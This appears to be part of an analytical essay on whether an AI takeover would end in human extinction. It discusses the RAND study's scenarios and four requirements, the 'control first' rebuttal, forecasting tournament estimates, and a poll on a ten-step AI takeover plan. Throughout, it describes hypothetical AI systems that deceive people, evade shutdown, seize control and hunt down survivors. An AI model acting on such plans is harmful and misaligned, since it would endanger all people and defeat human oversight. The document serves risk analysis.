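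Even a short delay would matter to an impatient AI. If it valued the future 10% less for each year it had to wait, a one-month delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped to gain by about 0.8%, roughly eight million times a billionth. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI would have less to gain from a future it had to wait for, and would be more willing to accept a deal with people.

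Competition could have the same effect on a patient AI. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every year, and one pauses growth for a month to protect people. It falls to 94% of its rival's size. If their industries double every month, it falls to half. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because a few days' lead could give one of them a much larger share of the total. Soares does not expect long fights over resources because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. His case therefore depends more on that AI having no concern for people.

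The competitors could agree to pause together, which would leave their relative positions unchanged, but each would gain by cheating. Binder describes the same problem among countries, where a country that banned robots would fall behind those that allowed them.

An AI might also care slightly about human survival but never act on it. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations rarely do a good job of pursuing minor priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. "Slight concern" is also ambiguous, because an AI might prefer people to be alive, other things being equal, but prefer one extra galaxy to a living Earth. It would then destroy the Earth to gain that galaxy, even if the galaxy were only a billionth of what it could reach.

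Hiding could also be fatal to survivors. Greenblatt thinks an AI that cared slightly about humans might boil the oceans but keep people alive in a shelter, because that would take fewer resources than preserving the planet. It could shelter only the people it knew about, so those still hidden would die unless they came forward or the AI went looking for them.

### If the AI wants people dead

Slight concern for people offers much less protection against an AI that wants to kill them. If sparing them takes a billionth of its resources, an AI willing to give up two billionths will not cause extinction as a side effect. But if the AI would give up 1% of its resources to have no humans left, its concern would have to be about five million times stronger to stop it. Greenblatt likewise thinks that extremely small motivations to spare people would do little to reduce deaths from a takeover or from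 a wish to kill, though very strong ones could reduce them.

Sparing people would take a negligible share of the resources of an AI that controlled a solar system, but so would searching the Earth for survivors for centuries. Even a very slight preference for humanity to be gone could then be enough for the AI to carry out the whole search.

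## What analysts and forecasters have concluded

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Forecasters have approached the question less directly, by estimating both the chance that a given cause leads to a global catastrophe and the chance that it leads to extinction. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives a rough value for *e*, the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction.

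### The RAND study

The RAND team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the team thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

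The word "conclusively" makes this hypothesis hard to refute, because even a scenario that would probably work does not refute it if one step is uncertain. The study is therefore more useful for identifying what an AI would need than for estimating how likely extinction is.

The RAND team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too spread out for the explosions to hit everyone. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a technology site's summary of the study, quotes the team as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". This finding applies to today's weapons.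 Once they have exploded, the fallout and cold are not aimed at anyone, and some people would survive them for much the same reasons as they would survive an impact winter.

Vermeer and colleagues were less sure about pathogens. They thought a designed pathogen could kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves from a disease that threatened the whole species, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them some other way. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but could not rule it out.

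The pathogen scenario therefore depends on an agent that can look for survivors. In 1918 a strict quarantine protected American Samoa from influenza, at least for a time, because a virus cannot search for people it has missed. If an AI were behind the outbreak, it could detect that the islanders were alive, and their survival would then depend on whether it had another way to reach them.

The team found that ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move to cooler places, even to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, so nobody would have to look for survivors. This scenario came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. They called it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though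 they were unsure what an AI would contribute to it.

The team also considered several methods used together. Each could then be less lethal than it would need to be alone, because one method could kill people who survived another. A pursuer gains the same advantage by changing its method after the first attack. The team added that a collapse would leave people less able to withstand the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to rebuild the population.

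### Four requirements

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it met four requirements:

- It would have to adopt extinction as its objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and hide its actions for long enough to succeed.
- It would have to keep operating without human maintainers, because killing the remaining survivors would take follow-up action after society had started to collapse.

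The last requirement is the most relevant to pursuing survivors. The Sociable quotes the team as saying that once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that destroyed its own power supply in the first attack would be no better at finding survivors than a virus.

The first requirement is less certain. Vermeer writes that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of the three threats they studied, but an AI that covered the planet with industry could kill everyone even if that was not its goal. Greenblatt attributes most of his estimated extinction risk to this kind of expansion.

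Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people greatly value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends measures that would also help against other threats, such as reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These would mostly make a catastrophe less likely to begin or spread, and would do little for people whom an AI was already hunting.

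### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three kinds of threat. Its main argument is that RAND studied the wrong order of events, because an AI would first take control, which requires far fewer deaths than extinction, and could then kill people by any means and over any period.

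The Observatory gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants. The country then surrendered. The Observatory adds that an AI might not need much force, because it could manipulate what people believe or pay them.

A commenter objects that the reply changes the question. RAND asked whether particular techniques could kill everyone, the commenter says, and nuclear weapons are no better at this when an AI is in charge. The Observatory's side answers that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, as happened in many historical genocides. It adds that an AI would probably keep control once it had gained it, so it would not need to hurry.

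The commenter is right about nuclear weapons, but governing the world would make it easier for an AI to cause extinction in other ways. The AI would already have the physical systems on RAND's list, would have no authorities to hide from, and could spend decades learning to operate without people. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of gaining each of these three capabilities. If the chances are independent, it has a 2.7% chance of gaining all three. If control brings all three together, and the AI has a 30% chance of gaining control, its chance of gaining all three is 30%. It would still need a reason to kill everyone, and the Observatory's argument does not include one.

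Surrender made sense to the Dutch because they expected to live under occupation, and they might have fought on if they had expected to die. An AI that intended to kill everyone would have to hide that intention, or be strong enough that resistance made no difference. The occupiers also did not control everyone in the country. They murdered about three quarters of its Jews, but more than 25,000 went into hiding, and most of those survived the war.

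People in hiding depended on neighbours whom the occupiers were not trying to kill, and they had to survive for less than three years after the mass deportations began. Survivors of an AI trying to kill everyone would have no such neighbours and no expected date of liberation. The Observatory's strongest point is therefore that the AI would have unlimited time, but this leads to extinction only if the AI stays in control and can kill people in every refuge faster than they reproduce.

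Taking control first would also change whom the AI had to look for. Most people would live at known addresses, depend on food the AI could cut off, and have no reason to hide until it was too late. The hardest people to reach would be those its government had never reached.

### What the 2022 tournament implies

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams. The table gives each group's median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe (at least 10% of people dead) and of extinction (fewer than 5,000 people alive) by 2100. The AI figures come from Hadshar, the pathogen figures from Williams, and the totals from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

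| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
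| Natural pathogens | Biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Other natural hazards | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| All causes | All experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Taken at face value, their figures imply that an AI catastrophe is about ten times as likely to end in extinction as a nuclear one, and about a hundred times as likely to do so as a natural pandemic. One would expect this if they thought an AI could go after the survivors.

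Other rows make that reading less convincing. Asteroids and volcanoes do not pursue survivors, yet the superforecasters' ratio for natural hazards other than pathogens is 9%, well above the ratio for nuclear war. This is probably because very few natural disasters could kill 10% of humanity, and those few are so large that they have a fair chance of killing everyone. The ratio partly measures how extreme an event must be to count as a catastrophe.

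The biorisk experts' ratio for engineered pathogens is higher than the AI experts' ratio for AI. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, so two or three people could have changed the median considerably. Williams suggests that some experts may have been thinking of an AI that released a pathogen on purpose. If so, their figure would include some of the danger also counted in the AI rows.

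Ratios of medians can also be badly misleading. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 30%, and the chance of extinction at 1%, 0.02% and 0.3% respectively. The medians are 2% and 0.3%, which implies that 15% of catastrophes end in extinction. But none of the forecasters believes anything close to that, since one thinks that every catastrophe would end in extinction and the other two think that 1% would.

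Even if most forecasters did think *e* was much higher for AI, they may not have been imagining an AI that hunts down survivors. An AI that kept control for decades could prevent recovery or make the planet uninhabitable without looking for anyone. The superforecasters' estimates for different dates are consistent with a threat that grows or lasts. They gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 0.0001% chance of causing extinction by then, a ratio of 1%. For 2100, the ratio was 18%. They evidently thought that only the catastrophes that later, presumably more capable systems might cause would be unusually hard to survive.

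A survey after the tournament asked how likely human extinction would be if artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The 23 experts gave 6% and 7%. Superforecasters thus put most of the risk after 2100, while experts put most of it before. A pursuit of survivors lasting many decades would fit the superforecasters' estimates, but so would a takeover that came late.

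The extinction estimates are also stated more precisely than their reliability justifies. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score them, so they rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would answer. This encourages careful thought about others' views but does not test whether those views are right. In an accompanying survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one form of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. Forecasters who regularly work with small probabilities would presumably be more consistent, but a ratio of two estimates is still no more reliable than the smaller estimate.

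### The argument from remote people

Hadshar collected the summaries that the tournament's teams wrote of their reasoning. The most common argument against extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult. Finding enough people would take vast resources, so an AI would have to be explicitly focused on extinction.

One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that perhaps 10,000 people, twice the threshold for extinction, belong to uncontacted groups that depend on nothing from the wider world. Another team argued that a single group that isolated itself completely could survive even the worst biological weapon.

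People in the Sahara and uncontacted peoples in the Amazon are much safer from a catastrophe that does not search for survivors than from an AI that does. People in the Sahara are far from cities, but many live in open country with little to hide them from the air, and they gather at wells that appear on maps. Uncontacted peoples in the Amazon have tree cover, but governments know roughly where many of them live because they have set aside land to protect them. Distance protects both groups from infection and the collapse of trade, but it protects them from a search only if the searcher has too few machines to make the journey.

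The forecasters' argument about motive is better. One team compared remote peoples to raccoons and argued that an AI would have no reason to exterminate either, because neither could threaten it. Another team thought an AI would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village, even if it wanted people's bodies as raw material. Well over 5,000 people live in places where an AI would have to hunt them down for no benefit to itself.

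This argument does not cover an AI that seeks human extinction for its own sake. It also depends on the AI leaving remote people's surroundings alone. Forecasters who gave higher estimates replied that extinction could be a side effect, for instance if the AI converted the Earth's matter into computers or cooled the planet to suit its machines.

Some teams thought that people would stop an AI before it could reach the last survivors. While it was still trying to take over mines, chip factories and robot production, the world's armed forces, which operate on every continent and under the sea, would be trying to destroy it. Those who disagreed expected an AI to develop technologies nobody had yet thought of. Both arguments are about whether the AI would win. If it did, the survivors would have no armed forces to protect them.

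*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's mind, despite having months to do so and incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the organisers' second attempt, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They disagreed so widely about whether a catastrophe would happen at all that a finer disagreement about whether the last few thousand people would survive it would be hard to detect in these totals.

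### Newer forecasts and the forecasters' record

A survey from May and June 2026 asked about AI catastrophes under different assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years at:

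| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. The institute calculated each person's ratio and took the median, which avoids the problem with ratios of medians. It did not report the same calculation for extinction. Applying the AI experts' 2022 ratio of 25% to the 10% figure would give a 2.5% chance of extinction. But the two surveys asked different people, and the ratio might be higher for an AI that could do any physical job.

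Other recent surveys address the question of the last survivors even less directly. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts on the chance of "catastrophic" outcomes, but set the threshold at a million deaths (about 0.012% of humanity) or $100 billion in losses.

Forecasters have consistently underestimated how fast AI would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

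The tournament's short-range questions show the same pattern. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them an average of 24.6%. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%.

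The superforecasters' estimate of extinction may also be too low. Among those who took the later survey, the median was 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, but 1% for extinction if general AI arrived by 2070. Anyone who now thinks such an AI is very likely by then should start from the higher figure. But faster progress would also make a non-fatal catastrophe more likely, so the probabilities of extinction and of catastrophe could both rise without changing *e*.

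The institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and how worried they were about long-range risk.

The forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics but overestimated it in physical technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Those industries depend heavily on subsidies and prices, which might not matter to an AI. Still, the early progress in mathematics doesn't imply that the machines for a worldwide search will also arrive early. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now.

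### A poll about an AI that has already won

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, ran a series of Twitter polls asking where people thought an AI's attempt to kill everyone would fail. Respondents had to assume a superintelligent AI that was loose on the internet, could copy itself and wanted everyone dead. To make the AI's task harder, Mowshowitz stipulated that it could not improve its own intelligence or use fundamentally new technology.

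The plan had ten steps. The AI would make money, hire people, use them to get things done, stop rival AIs from existing and gather more power, repeating these steps as necessary. People would fail to shut it down, and its human allies would take control. The AI would then automate the infrastructure it needed and kill everyone. Respondents judged whether each step would work if all the earlier ones had.

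Respondents were most doubtful about the step of stopping rival AIs, which 48.6% thought would probably fail and 43.7% thought would probably work. At the last step, when the AI controlled the world and had automated everything it depended on, about a third still thought humans would probably survive. On the plan as a whole, 34.1% favoured the AI and 49.1% did not.

Mowshowitz found it baffling that people doubt an AI could kill the last survivors, since by then it would have effectively unlimited resources and nobody left to oppose it. He thinks people who imagine survivors in caves or bunkers do not understand what it means to face an intelligent adversary.

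The poll is weak evidence of what people believe about that step. The respondents were self-selected, and many seem to have ignored the instruction to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded. If everyone had given each of the ten steps an independent 70% chance, the whole plan would have had a 3% chance, and hardly anyone should have favoured the AI. Mowshowitz infers that much the same 30% of people rejected nearly every later step. They were probably rejecting the idea of such a powerful AI rather than judging how well people can hide.

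The ban on new technology may also have affected the answers. Mowshowitz concedes that some people could have taken it to mean that the AI lacked the tools to automate its infrastructure. They could equally have taken it to mean that the AI had no way into a deep shelter. Doubting the last step would be quite reasonable if the AI had only existing machines and a few years, but the poll set no deadline, and an AI with the whole world's industry could build far more machines than anyone has now.

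Mowshowitz also argues that once an AI is in control, the difference between mass death and extinction matters little. If 1% of people lived out their lives in bunkers under the AI's rule, the other 99% would still be dead and humanity could never recover. Even if he is right, that does not make extinction more likely. The poll also gave doubters no way to explain their answers. They may have thought that the AI would fail to find the last people, fail to reach them, or choose to stop looking.
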